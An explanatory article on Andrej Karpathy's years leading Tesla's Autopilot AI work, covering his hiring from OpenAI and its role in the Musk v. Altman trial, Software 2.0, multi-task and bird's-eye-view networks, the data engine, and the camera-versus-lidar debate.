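# Andrej Karpathy at Tesla, 2017 to 2022

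## How Karpathy came to Tesla from OpenAI

Andrej Karpathy is a computer scientist who led the artificial intelligence work behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, from June 2017 to July 2022. His field is computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. He took a degree in computer science and physics at the University of Toronto in 2009 and later spent three summers as an intern at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's newest Autopilot Vision head*. At Stanford he wrote a doctorate on connecting images with language under Fei-Fei Li, a leading vision researcher. He also created and taught the university's first course on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

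OpenAI, then a small nonprofit research laboratory, named Karpathy as a founding member when it opened in December 2015. The car-news site Electrek reports that he started working there in September 2016, after his doctorate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was also a co-founder and board member of OpenAI. His roles at both organizations explain how Karpathy came to Tesla and why lawyers were still arguing about the hire nine years later.

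### Autopilot in the spring of 2017

Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to watch the road, take over when the software errs, and take responsibility for what the car does. A driverless car is much harder to build because nobody is there to correct it. In 2017, American drivers had a little over one death for every 100 million miles. Software that needs a correction every thousand miles can be a good assistant on a motorway, but without a driver it would make an uncorrected error about once a month in an ordinary private car.

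Tesla uses the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) for its more advanced driving software, which still needs a driver to supervise it in customers' cars. The company began selling FSD in October 2016, well before the software existed. When Karpathy joined, Tesla had already promised FSD but was struggling with its less advanced driving software.

The struggle began with Tesla's split from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. The first Autopilot, released in 2015, depended on a Mobileye chip that detected lane lines and vehicles in images from a single forward camera. The two companies fell out in July 2016, two months after a Tesla driver died in a crash with Autopilot engaged. Mobileye's chairman said Tesla was pushing the technology beyond what was safe. Tesla replied that Mobileye had tried to make it stop developing its own vision software.

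From October 2016 Tesla built its cars with eight cameras, a forward radar, ultrasonic sensors for short distances and a computer based on Nvidia chips. Tesla now had to develop its own software to interpret the camera images. At first the new cars lacked features that Mobileye's chip had made possible in the old ones, including automatic emergency braking, and Tesla spent the following months restoring them.

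### Neural networks, labels and sensors

What Tesla had lost with Mobileye was chiefly a set of working neural networks. A camera image reaches a computer as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. A neural network is a program that turns such numbers into an answer, for instance "stop sign, upper right", by passing them through many layers of simple arithmetic. A typical unit in one of these layers computes

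output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are its inputs and the w's and b are adjustable numbers, the weights. A large network has millions of them, and no programmer sets them by hand.

Training finds the weights from examples. Each example pairs an image with a label, the correct answer, such as a box that a person has drawn around a stop sign. The training program runs the image through the network, measures the error L between the network's answer and the label, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

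w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After very many steps, the network's output is correct for most of its training images. Its accuracy on images of new streets depends largely on how varied the training examples were and how accurately they were labeled.

Karpathy had first-hand experience of labelling. As a student he worked on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that Li's group had assembled, and he took its recognition test himself to compare a person's performance with that of neural networks. On 1,500 photographs, with five guesses allowed for each, he missed the right answer 5.1 per cent of the time, against 6.8 per cent for the best network of 2014. For his doctorate he worked on networks that did more than give a whole picture a single name. Tesla's announcement of the hire, printed in Teslarati's *Tesla replaces head of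 Autopilot with OpenAI's neural net researcher*, gave the example of a program that finds a cat in a photograph and also reports that it is orange and spotted and is riding a skateboard with red wheels. Driving requires something similar, since a car's software has to detect where each object is and what it is doing.

The main weakness of cameras for this purpose is that they do not measure distance. A lidar measures it by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. Light travels at a known speed c, so a pulse that returns after time t has hit an object c·t/2 away. An echo after 200 billionths of a second, for example, means the object is 30 metres away. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar uses radio waves. It also measures distance, and it uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast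 an object is approaching or receding, but the automotive radars of the time gave only a crude idea of shape.

Most companies developing driverless cars, including Google's sister company Waymo, used lidar and high-definition maps, which are made in advance and accurate to centimetres, so that the car can work out where it is. Tesla sold its cars without lidar, so its neural networks would have to infer from flat images most of what lidar measures directly. Tesla had made that decision before Karpathy joined, and it made the person in charge of vision unusually important to the programme.

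### The post and its limits

Tesla had by then lost two of the people responsible for this work. David Nistér, its vice president of Autopilot vision, had left for the chipmaker Nvidia earlier in 2017, and the technology site WonderHowTo took Karpathy to be his replacement. Chris Lattner, who had created the programming language Swift at Apple, joined to lead Autopilot software but left in June after about six months. Neither side explained much. Lattner wrote that Tesla "isn't a good fit for me after all", and Tesla said nearly the same of him.

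Lattner's departure and Karpathy's appointment became public together. Karpathy took over only part of Lattner's role, although some headlines described him as Lattner's replacement. Tesla made him Director of AI and Autopilot Vision, reporting directly to Musk. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot*, citing Tesla's own statements, reported that Lattner's wider responsibility for software went to Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer who already ran Autopilot hardware. This put Keller in charge of Autopilot as a whole, and Karpathy was to "work closely" with him.

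This division of work continued after Keller left in 2018. When Tesla presented its self-driving work to investors in April 2019, Pete Bannon explained the company's new computer chip, Karpathy explained the neural networks, and Stuart Bowers, then vice president of engineering, explained how the rest of the software fitted around them. At a similar event in August 2021, Ashok Elluswamy presented the planner, the part of the software that uses what the car perceives to decide where it goes. Karpathy had become senior director of AI by the time he left. *The chief brain behind Tesla's acclaimed self-driving program is out* (Hetzner, 2022) listed Elluswamy and Milan Kovac as directors at that time. Musk once wrote on Twitter that Elluswamy was the head of Autopilot engineering and that people gave Karpathy, and Musk himself, too much credit.

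Karpathy was responsible for perception. His team labelled the data, designed and trained the networks and got them running on the car's computer. His responsibilities grew over the years because he wanted trained networks to replace more and more of the driving code that engineers had written by hand, an idea he called Software 2.0. Musk decided on the sensors, the release dates and the promises to customers. Karpathy defended several of those decisions in public, which is probably one reason outsiders credited or blamed him for them.

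### The hire as evidence in *Musk v. Altman*

In 2017 the press treated the move as a curiosity. Quartz joked in the headline of *Elon Musk has poached a top mind in AI research* that Musk had taken Karpathy "from himself", and MIT Technology Review (2017) wondered whether the appointment might mean Tesla planned to rethink how its automated driving worked. Electrek pointed out that Musk had moved people between his companies before, and had once brought in a software director from SpaceX to lead the Autopilot team briefly.

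The comparison with SpaceX is weaker than it looks, because SpaceX was Musk's company, while OpenAI was a nonprofit with other founders and donors. Musk sat on its board, which gave him a fiduciary duty, or legal obligation, to act in its interest. He stayed on the board for about eight months after the hire. OpenAI's published timeline dates his resignation as co-chair to February 2018, and Musk publicly attributed it to a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work.

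Karpathy's move to Tesla later came up in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. At the trial, which began in April 2026 in Oakland, California, OpenAI's lawyers used the hire to argue that Musk had worked against the nonprofit while he was supposed to be looking after it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that William Savitt, cross-examining Musk for OpenAI, suggested that he had tried in 2017 to hire its top researchers for his other companies. Savitt reminded the jury of Karpathy and showed them an email in which Musk told an executive of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with pitching jobs there to OpenAI's people. "I believe it's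 a free world," Musk answered, adding that people should have the right to work where they want. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman later testified more broadly that Musk had tried to poach OpenAI's talent.

A second email concerned Karpathy directly. Musk wrote to a Tesla vice president that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me" and that "it had to be done", according to Electrek's *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* (2026). Tesla confirmed the hire on 20 June 2017, according to *Tesla Shakes Up Its Autonomous Vehicle Team* (2017), which the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench published the next day. Musk was expecting anger at OpenAI when he wrote the email, so it belongs to that June too. Electrek lists the recruitment under late 2017, and other reports have put the email in October, but both dates are too late. The timing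 matters a little because the hire came before Musk and the other founders quarrelled, in August and September 2017, over who would control a for-profit arm of OpenAI. An October date would make the hire look like a reprisal for that quarrel.

Musk and Brockman gave conflicting testimony about the hire. Musk testified that Karpathy joined Tesla only after he had planned to leave OpenAI. According to a CNBC court report quoted in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*, Brockman said that after hiring Karpathy, Musk came to him with "an apology and a confession", and that neither man had told him beforehand that Karpathy meant to leave.

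Brockman's testimony doesn't quite contradict Musk's account, though Electrek reads it as a flat contradiction. Karpathy could have decided to leave without telling Brockman, the laboratory's president, who could testify only to what he had heard. Brockman also said that he often dealt with go-betweens because Musk was seldom available. One was Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI without pay and, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* recounts, later worked for Musk at Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX. News could easily have travelled slowly through these go-betweens.

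The email is harder to reconcile with Musk's account. If Musk only offered a job to a man who was already leaving, he had little to apologise for and little reason to write that it "had to be done". But he may have thought that OpenAI's other leaders could still persuade Karpathy to stay, and that they would resent losing the chance to try. Both witnesses also had a stake in the answer, Musk as the plaintiff and Brockman as a defendant.

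In a 2021 interview, which predates the lawsuit, Karpathy said he had done some consulting for Tesla before he took the job. His account makes the move look more gradual than either side's version in court. It is consistent with Brockman's testimony that Musk enlisted several OpenAI employees for months of unpaid work at Tesla in 2017, mainly to overhaul how the Autopilot team was developing self-driving technology. If some of that work came before June, Musk had a chance to see what OpenAI's researchers could do for his cars, and Karpathy could learn about Tesla's self-driving work firsthand, before anyone discussed a post. That Musk borrowed staff from a charity also suggests how badly Autopilot needed help in the year after Tesla's split with Mobileye.

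The jury never had to decide between these accounts, because it rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 as filed too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

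## Software 2.0: replacing hand-written driving code with neural networks

In November 2017, five months after joining Tesla, Karpathy published an essay called "Software 2.0". It was about programming in general, but he spent most of the next five years applying its ideas to Autopilot. People write ordinary software, which he called Software 1.0, line by line. For a Software 2.0 program, they specify a goal, collect a dataset of examples and lay out the structure of a neural network. An optimisation procedure then finds the network's weights, which are the program.

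The program has to be a neural network because of how training works. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, a course summary of one of his talks, describes training as a search for a good program, but only among programs that vary continuously. Changing one weight in a neural network by a thousandth shifts the output slightly, and calculus gives the direction for the next change. A C++ program, by contrast, will probably fail to compile if one character is changed, and the failure doesn't show what to try next.

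Karpathy's main evidence was the history of image recognition, his own field. He reviewed it in a 2018 talk, which Collins summarises in *Software 2.0 by Andrej Karpathy*. In the 1990s, researchers worked out by hand which features a program should extract from a picture, and trained only the step after that. From 2012, they specified the rough structure of a network and let training find the features too, which gave better results. Karpathy concluded that engineers should design less and optimise more, provided they can score the result. That condition matters for driving because it is harder to score how politely a car merges than how well it detects kerbs.

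### The two code bases inside Autopilot

Autopilot's software takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration commands. When Karpathy arrived, its neural networks analysed one image at a time. In a 2025 talk (*transcription of Andrej Karpathy*), he recalled "a ton of C++ code" around the networks, which did nearly everything else.

Over the following years the networks grew and took over work done by C++ code, which engineers then deleted. Karpathy said that Software 2.0 "ate through" the Autopilot software. The networks at first recognised things in single images, then combined images from different cameras and moments, and later moved towards planning.

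There were two practical reasons to keep replacing hand-written code with neural networks. Code that receives only a network's output, such as "kerb at this pixel", can't use anything else in the image that might have helped. Training also can't improve the network and the code together, because the error signal doesn't pass through the C++.

### One shared base, many tasks

A driving program has to detect lane lines, vehicles, traffic lights, signs, kerbs and crossings, and most of these categories divide further. A moving object, for example, may be a bus, a pedestrian or a cat. In *post Tesla Karpathy Pytorch*, an autumn 2019 talk about the software library his team used for training, Karpathy counted almost 100 tasks, too many for the car's computer to run a full network for each.

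Tesla therefore used multi-task networks, which it called HydraNets. A shared base processes each image once, and many small output networks, called heads, use the result for different tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the base takes 10 milliseconds and each head takes 0.1. A hundred tasks then take 20 milliseconds with a shared base, but just over a second if each task has its own base. Tesla's cameras delivered about 36 images a second, which leaves about 28 milliseconds to process each one.

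Training such a network means serving all its tasks at once. Each task t has its own error Lₜ, and the training program reduces a weighted sum:

L = Σ wₜLₜ

Engineers can set the weightings wₜ by hand or let training adjust them, according to the Stanford course notes *Week 1, Lecture 2*, which use Tesla's HydraNet as an example. A weight θ in the shared base then moves by

θ ← θ − η · Σ wₜ · ∂Lₜ/∂θ

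so every task pulls on the same number. Say that raising θ slightly would cut the lane-line error by three units and increase the traffic-light error by one. With equal weightings the program raises θ, and the car gets worse at traffic lights. If engineers give traffic lights more than three times the weighting, the lane lines suffer instead. A task can also dominate the sum just because its error runs to larger numbers.

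*When Multi-Task Learning Works* (2020), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, traces this harm to three factors: the capacity of the shared base, the similarity of the tasks and the way training proceeds. Tasks compete for the same units in a small base, but in a very large one, training can store each task separately. This ends the interference, but it also means that no task benefits from the examples collected for another.

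Sharing a base also affected how people worked. At AI Day, the August 2021 event where Musk and Karpathy presented Tesla's research, Karpathy explained that engineers could save the base's output to disk and retrain a single head on it. They could then improve stop sign detection without retesting traffic light detection. This worked only while the base stayed frozen, and the team occasionally retrained everything together, which changed the shared weights beneath every head. By 2021 the network had further levels of branching between the base and the final outputs, and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports that about 50 people could work on one network this way.

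In February 2020 Karpathy said the whole system had 48 networks, which made 1,000 distinct predictions and took 70,000 GPU hours to train (GPUs are the chips used for training). He had given the same numbers in the 2019 talk, adding that training would take a year on a single machine with eight GPUs. A few dozen people maintained the system and had to make sure that no new version made any of the 1,000 predictions worse.

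### Why projecting road edges failed

Mapping road edges is the clearest example of a job that moved from C++ into a neural network. In autumn 2019 Tesla released Smart Summon, which drives a car across a car park to its owner. A network marked the kerbs in each camera's image. Hand-written code, which the team called the occupancy tracker, projected those marks onto the ground and stitched them together across cameras and over time.

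To project a mark, the code needs to know how far away it is, and an image gives only its position in the picture. On flat ground, geometry supplies the distance. For a level camera,

d = f·h / y

where d is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, h the camera's height and y the number of pixels between the mark and the horizon. Take 1,000 pixels and 1.4 metres as illustrative values. A kerb 10 metres away then lies 140 pixels below the horizon, and a kerb 100 metres away only 14. An error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about

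Δd ≈ d² / (f·h)

The error grows with the square of the distance, from about 7 centimetres at 10 metres to about 7 metres at 100 metres. An error of 7 metres would misplace the mouth of a side street by more than a car's length.

The error is larger on real roads, because they are not flat and cars do not stay level. If the nose dips by a tenth of a degree under braking, the picture shifts by nearly two pixels, which adds more than 10 metres of error at a distance of 100 metres. If the road climbs by one metre over that distance, the kerb appears 4 pixels below the horizon, and the flat-ground formula puts it 350 metres away.

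At AI Day, Karpathy showed that lines and kerbs that looked excellent in the camera images became useless once the code projected them onto the ground. The occupancy tracker had many parameters, which the engineers found extremely hard to tune by hand. Where a parked car hid the kerb, the image had no kerb pixels to mark. A nearby vehicle could stretch across five of the eight cameras, so no image contained all of it, and the code had to work out which fragments belonged together.

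### Predicting the road from above

Tesla replaced the projection step with a bird's-eye-view network, which takes images from several cameras and directly outputs the road layout as seen from above. Training then penalises errors in position on the ground, which matter to the car, rather than errors in the image. The network can also learn regularities, such as that a kerb usually continues behind a parked car. However, the labels must also be in ground coordinates, which outlines drawn on single images don't provide.

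In 2019, an early version combined three cameras and predicted the corridors and intersections of a car park. A recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, did the stitching that C++ code had done before. Karpathy calculated that training on video from eight cameras, with 16 moments per example and 32 examples at a time, could require 4,096 images, too many for one GPU to hold in memory with all their intermediate results.

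Distance itself can also come from training, and here Karpathy described a method that needs no labels. The network estimates a depth D(p) for every pixel p of a video frame. From that depth and the camera's movement, the training program computes where the same point should appear in the next frame:

p′ = π(R · D(p) · K⁻¹p + t)

K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift between the frames, and π projects the point into the second frame. The error is the difference in colour between p in the first frame and p′ in the second. If the depth is wrong, p′ lands on the wrong spot and the colours usually differ. On a blank wall the colours match almost anywhere, so the method learns little there. A moving car breaks the assumption that only the camera has moved.

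By AI Day the pieces formed one large network. Its first layer corrected for slight differences in camera angle between cars by warping each image into what a standard virtual camera would have recorded. A base network then extracted features from each image at several scales. The coarse features helped to interpret the fine ones. For example, a smudge of a few pixels is more likely to be a car if it lies at the motorway's vanishing point.

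The next step combined the cameras. Karpathy's team could not use a fixed rule for which part of which image belongs to which patch of road, because the answer changes with the slope of the road and with whatever is in the way. They used a transformer, the type of network that also underlies today's language models. It gives each cell i of the ground plan a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, which encodes the cell's position and the kind of evidence relevant to it. Each image region j gets a key kⱼ, which encodes what the region contains and roughly where, and a value vⱼ, which holds the information to pass on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result for a cell is

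outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The better a region's key matches the query, the more that region contributes. If a lorry blocks the usual view of a patch of road, the match with that region weakens and other regions contribute more.

The network also needed memory. It stored its features in a queue about every 27 milliseconds, so that a car briefly hidden behind another did not drop out of the predictions. But one minute at a red light added more than 2,000 entries, nearly all alike, which could push out the features of a lane arrow the car had passed 50 metres back. Tesla therefore added a second queue that stored features each time the car had travelled a fixed distance. Another module kept a grid of the surroundings and updated only the cells near the car and in view.

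Karpathy's clips showed steadier boxes around large vehicles, cars that stayed tracked while hidden, and speed estimates close to those of the radar that Tesla was then removing. He called the improvement in road edges "night and day". The clips were selected, and they were shown without error rates at an event that Musk had opened as a recruiting pitch. They therefore show which mistakes the new design could avoid, but not how often it avoided them. Karpathy acknowledged that the network combined space and time rather late in its processing, and that the car needed a lot of computation to use the network's dense output grids under tight time limits.

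### The planner, and the costs of learning

In 2020 Karpathy argued that the planner should become a trained network too. The case for this resembles the case against the occupancy tracker. Rules for merging or giving way involve many thresholds that affect one another, and good drivers can rarely say what thresholds they use.

Little of this was in the cars by AI Day. The planner that Elluswamy presented there searched through thousands of possible manoeuvres with simple physical models, chose one, and smoothed it into a path for the next 10 seconds or so. It ran the same planning for other vehicles to estimate whether an oncoming driver would give way. Elluswamy used a parking problem to show what learning might add. A standard search guided only by the distance to the parking space examined 400,000 positions. Adding a navigation route reduced that to 22,000, while a different kind of search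 guided by a neural network needed 288. But the network had trained only for that simplified problem, and even the future design he outlined kept an explicit planning step at the end.

Karpathy was open about the drawbacks of learned code. Engineers have only indirect control, because they can't edit a specific rule when they dislike how the car behaves. Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack* prints his own summary of a 2018 talk, which says that developers curate datasets that "indirectly influence the code". Iteration is slow, since every change requires another round of training and testing. His team also kept some of the old rules as guard rails around the networks, so the C++ code shrank but did not disappear.

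### What the critics said

The data scientist Vicki Boykis answered the essay within weeks in *Data ex machina*, objecting that Karpathy had left out human judgment. The six steps in building a network are collecting data, cleaning it, choosing features, designing the network, training it and evaluating the result. Boykis thought a computer could take over only the design and the training.

Tesla's practice mostly bears this out. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot* reports that one of the two main groups in Karpathy's team built the network, while the other chose the labelled images for it. The team's half-joking long-term goal, "operation vacation", was to automate everything so that the engineers could go on holiday while Autopilot kept improving, though the labelling staff would still have had to work. But Boykis goes too far in suggesting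 that Karpathy had no place for judgment. In his talks, people use judgment to choose examples rather than to write rules.

A more serious objection is that networks can "silently fail" by absorbing biases from their training data, a warning Boykis quotes from Karpathy's own essay. A conventional program often crashes or reports an error when it meets something unexpected, but a network still produces an answer, and nobody can find out why by reading through its millions of weights. Boykis asked what happens when a network can't tell whether a light is red or green and nobody understands why.

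Tesla relied on testing, turning wrong predictions into new tests and checking each version of the network against them. This catches known failures but does not explain them or reveal unknown ones. The multi-task design made failures somewhat easier to trace, because engineers could look at the predicted kerbs and traffic lights and see which one was wrong. A network that goes straight from images to steering, as Tesla's did after Karpathy left, loses much of that advantage.

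Other critics doubted that learned programs would replace ordinary ones. Chris Lattner, who had led Autopilot software until the month Karpathy arrived, accepted Software 2.0 as a new way of programming but did not think it was the answer to every problem. Collins cites Lattner's example of a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer. Nobody would want to build one from a neural network, which takes far more hardware and energy than ordinary code.

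Eight years later, ordinary code was still in wide use, and Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, gave the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and Microsoft Word as examples. He also repeated an engineer's rule of thumb from an online discussion that neural networks take over where nobody can write an exact specification and data are plentiful. The rule fits Autopilot. No one can specify what a kerb looks like in every light, but Tesla had pictures of millions of them. A speed limit takes one line of code. Karpathy joined the discussion to say that his version numbers are categories, not a ranking, and that the different kinds of software will coexist. This claim is more modest and better supported than the image of one kind of software eating the other.

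### Software 3.0

In a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator on 17 June 2025 (the date given in *What's Software 3.0?*, 2025), Karpathy proposed another category, Software 3.0, for plain-English instructions to a large language model. His example was a program that decides whether a text is positive or negative. A programmer can write rules for it in Python, train a network on labelled texts, or describe the task to a language model and add a few examples.

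The networks Karpathy had built at Tesla could do only the tasks they were trained for, such as detecting stop signs, and a new task required new data and more training. A user can give a language model a new task by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. This removes much of the delay Karpathy complained of at Tesla, but language models can still fail silently. Karpathy warned that they make things up and commit errors no person would, and he advised programmers to take their output in small pieces and check each one. In a later interview, summarised in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that such models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check reliably. He had attached much the same condition to Software 2.0 in 2018.

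Language models now also generate Software 1.0 code. Trencseni proposed the term "Software 1.5" for conventional programs that people write with a model's help, and expected that models would soon help write practically every line of code at technology companies.

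## The data engine: how Tesla's cars supplied the training examples

In Software 2.0, much of a programmer's work is choosing examples, and Tesla could collect its examples from customers' cars. At Autonomy Day, Tesla's investor event in April 2019, Karpathy explained how, starting with lane lines. If engineers collect images from the cars at random, most show straight motorway. A network trained on those images may predict a straight lane on a residential street that bends, because nothing in its training distinguished the painted lines from the trees and houses beside them. Engineers can't directly tell the network which of these matter, and can only add many correctly labelled images of bends until its predictions on bends improve.

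Karpathy therefore wanted varied data as much as plentiful data, and he wanted it from real roads. Tesla had a simulator, but he doubted that anyone could simulate how people at a construction site react to one another and to the car. Tesla's cars had also recorded a lorry carrying a lorry that carried another lorry, which nobody would think to simulate. Niedermeyer (2019), in *Tesla’s Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered*, objected that this argument ignored how Waymo and Nvidia took situations from real driving and simulated many variations of them. Tesla later did much the same. At AI Day in 2021, Elluswamy showed software that rebuilt recorded Autopilot failures as simulations, and said that Tesla had already trained the networks in customers' cars on about 300 million simulated images.

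### From first detector to release

Karpathy called Tesla's collection process the data engine. Labellers marked up a starting set of images, and the team trained a first detector on them. Tesla then installed the detector in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it processed live camera images but did not affect the driving.

Other software in the car checks for signs of error, called triggers. One trigger is a detection that flickers, since a real stop sign does not vanish for a tenth of a second. Another is a sign that the network detects only at close range, although it must have been in view for some time. The car can also compare the network's output with a map that lists a stop sign at the junction. Such a map is far less detailed than the high-definition maps Tesla rejected. A driver taking over from Autopilot is also a trigger.

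When a trigger fires, the car saves a recording and uploads it. The team adds the failure to its tests, collects many similar cases from the cars, has labellers mark them correctly, and retrains the network. The team then installs the new version in the cars and repeats the cycle. Once the error rate is low enough, Tesla lets the network influence the driving.

The labels also reflect decisions about what the car needs. When Karpathy arrived, the network detected a car with a bicycle on its rear rack as two objects, a car and a bicycle. This was accurate in a way, but the planner would have had to allow for a bicycle travelling right behind a car at motorway speed. The team decided to label the pair as one car, collected more images of loaded racks, and retrained the detector.

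### Drivers and hindsight as sources of labels

Some tasks needed no human labellers. Karpathy's example was the cut-in, when a vehicle from the next lane moves in front of the car. Tesla's cars uploaded recordings in which this had happened, and a computer went back to the earlier images and labelled them with what came later. For a vehicle seen at time t, the label is

y(t) = 1 if the vehicle enters the lane between t and t + T, otherwise 0

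where T is how far ahead the network should predict. Tesla gathered about half a million images this way. Nobody wrote a rule about indicators or sideways drift, because the network could pick up such cues from the examples.

In shadow mode, the cut-in network missed some cut-ins and raised false alarms about others, for instance when a car touched the lane line but stayed in its lane. The next few seconds of the recording showed whether the car had cut in, so these errors became new training examples without anyone labelling them by hand. After several rounds of this, Tesla switched the network on about three months before Autonomy Day.

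Drivers provided the labels for the car's path by steering. Tesla used the car's GPS, motion sensors and wheel angle to work out the route a driver took through a junction, then trained the network to predict that route from the camera images, a technique called imitation learning. Karpathy said this method had enabled Autopilot to drive the looping slip roads of cloverleaf interchanges, which Autopilot could not do until about five months before he spoke. A network trained this way copies bad driving as readily as good. Karpathy mentioned that Tesla might use only the better drivers, but he did not explain how it would pick them.

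### Stop signs behind leaves

At the ScaledML conference in February 2020, Karpathy described a harder case, detecting stop signs. The signs are simple objects, but they also hang from school buses, appear in the hands of construction workers and get hidden by foliage. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, the engineers noticed the signs behind foliage because detections of them flickered. They trained an extra detector on the few examples of hidden signs they already had, then sent it to the cars to find and upload anything similar.

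This detector could be poor and still save a great deal of work. The number of uploads needed is

uploads = true cases wanted / share of uploads that are right

If about 10 per cent of the returned images really show a hidden stop sign, collecting 10,000 examples takes about 100,000 uploads. If one random image in 1,000 shows such a sign, collecting the same number by random sampling would take 10 million uploads. At two seconds an image, a labeller could sort 100,000 images in about 56 hours, but 10 million would take more than 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

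One weakness of the method, which these numbers don't reflect, is that the detector returns hidden signs that resemble the ones it trained on. If it misses every sign behind a certain kind of hedge, none of those images come back, and the training set grows without them. Other triggers have to find these cases, which is a good reason to have many different kinds.

### Test sets and Operation Vacation

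Engineers also need to know whether the new images helped, and an average score may not show this. If one stop sign in 1,000 is heavily overgrown, a network that misses all of those and detects all the others still scores 99.9 per cent. Karpathy's team therefore built separate test sets by hand for particular conditions, such as signs behind leaves or lane lines in tunnels. By AI Day, Tesla was running more than a million evaluations a week on over 3,000 of the computers it installs in its cars. These tests can't measure how often the network fails on ordinary roads, because the engineers chose the cases.

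Once a team has labelled data and good test sets, software can do much of the rest of the cycle. Operation Vacation, the team's plan to automate its own engineers' work, depended on this. Training and testing were easier to automate than inventing the triggers. In June 2021 someone asked Karpathy whether a computer could invent those too, and he doubted it. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports his explanation that a general trigger would not match the ways the network actually fails. Somebody has to "intuit", for example, that driving into a tunnel is difficult.

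### Replacing the radar

Karpathy described the data engine's largest job so far while answering questions at a workshop of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading research conference. Tesla had begun shipping Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar three weeks earlier. The neural networks that processed camera images now had to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles, which radar had measured directly.

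Dynamically Typed reports that Tesla's engineers wrote 221 triggers for this project. Some fired when the cameras' readings conflicted with one another or with the radar's, others at tunnel entrances or when a car had objects on its roof. The network went through seven rounds in shadow mode. The resulting training set held one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects and took up 1.5 petabytes.

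One million ten-second videos amount to about 2,800 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive an hour a day produce that much, on average, in about four minutes. The radar project used a tiny, carefully chosen part of what the cars' cameras captured, although Musk had told investors at Autonomy Day that everyone was "training the network all the time". The six billion labels average 6,000 per video, or roughly 17 at each moment if the cameras record 36 images a second, so the total probably includes a separate label for the same vehicle in every image where it appears.

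People could not have labelled all this by hand in time. Auto-labelling runs on Tesla's servers after the event, with networks too large and slow for a car. It can also use the later part of a recording, which a moving car doesn't have. Suppose a program estimates a vehicle's speed from its positions x at moments Δ seconds apart. In the car it has only the past:

v ≈ [x(t) − x(t − Δ)] / Δ

On the server it can use both sides:

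v ≈ [x(t + Δ) − x(t − Δ)] / 2Δ

If the vehicle is braking steadily at 6 metres per second squared and Δ is half a second, the estimate from the past is 1.5 metres per second too high, or more than 5 kilometres an hour. In the two-sided estimate, the errors from the two sides cancel out. Hindsight also helps when a pedestrian passes behind a parked van, because the program can join the pedestrian's track from before they disappeared to the track from after they reappeared.

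Tesla used radar to help train the camera-based system that replaced it. At Autonomy Day, Karpathy had already shown radar readings being used to label the distance to vehicles in camera images, and the 2021 auto-labelling combined radar with the large networks and human corrections. At AI Day, Elluswamy described a case in which a lorry shed snow over the cameras and an early version of the network lost track of the car ahead. Tesla collected similar recordings from its customers and auto-labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which he thought would have taken people several months.

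Tesla still employed many labellers. When Karpathy joined, it used an outside company, but he found the work slow and of middling quality, and by 2021 Tesla had more than 1,000 labellers of its own. They started by drawing outlines on single images. Later they marked objects once in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and software projected the labels into every camera image. Karpathy thought people were better at identifying objects and computers were better at locating them. TechTalks noted that he didn't say how much human correction the radar project had required.

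In his CVPR talk, Karpathy described the cluster of 5,760 Nvidia GPUs that trained the networks. Some reports confuse it with Dojo, Tesla's separate project to build a training computer from chips it designed itself. At AI Day, two months after the talk, the Dojo team had only just run its first networks on a single module.

### The dispute over lidar, maps and radar

At Autonomy Day, Karpathy argued against using lidar in driverless cars. He said that people drive by sight, without lasers, and that road signs, signals and markings are designed to be seen. A few lidar points may not show whether an object on the road ahead is a tyre or a plastic bag. Because a driverless car needs excellent vision anyway, he considered lidar a crutch that allows quick demonstrations but postpones the real problem of visual recognition.

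People's ability to drive with their eyes and brains doesn't prove that eight cameras and a neural network are sufficient. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, agreed with Tesla that cameras were cheap enough to put in every car and that the gap in accuracy between cameras and lidar had narrowed, partly through his own work on estimating depth from images. But he had doubts about rare events, saying that some situations are unique and "unique cases you can't train for".

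Leaf Jiang, who runs the rival camera company NODAR, warned that neural networks can mistake a child 25 metres away for an adult at 50. The mistake is possible because a 1.8-metre adult at 50 metres appears as tall in the image as a 0.9-metre child at 25. The position of their feet on the road would usually distinguish them, but a parked car can hide the feet. Jiang had a commercial interest in the warning, since NODAR's system avoids the ambiguity by comparing images from two cameras mounted far apart. Lidar also avoids it, by measuring the distance directly.

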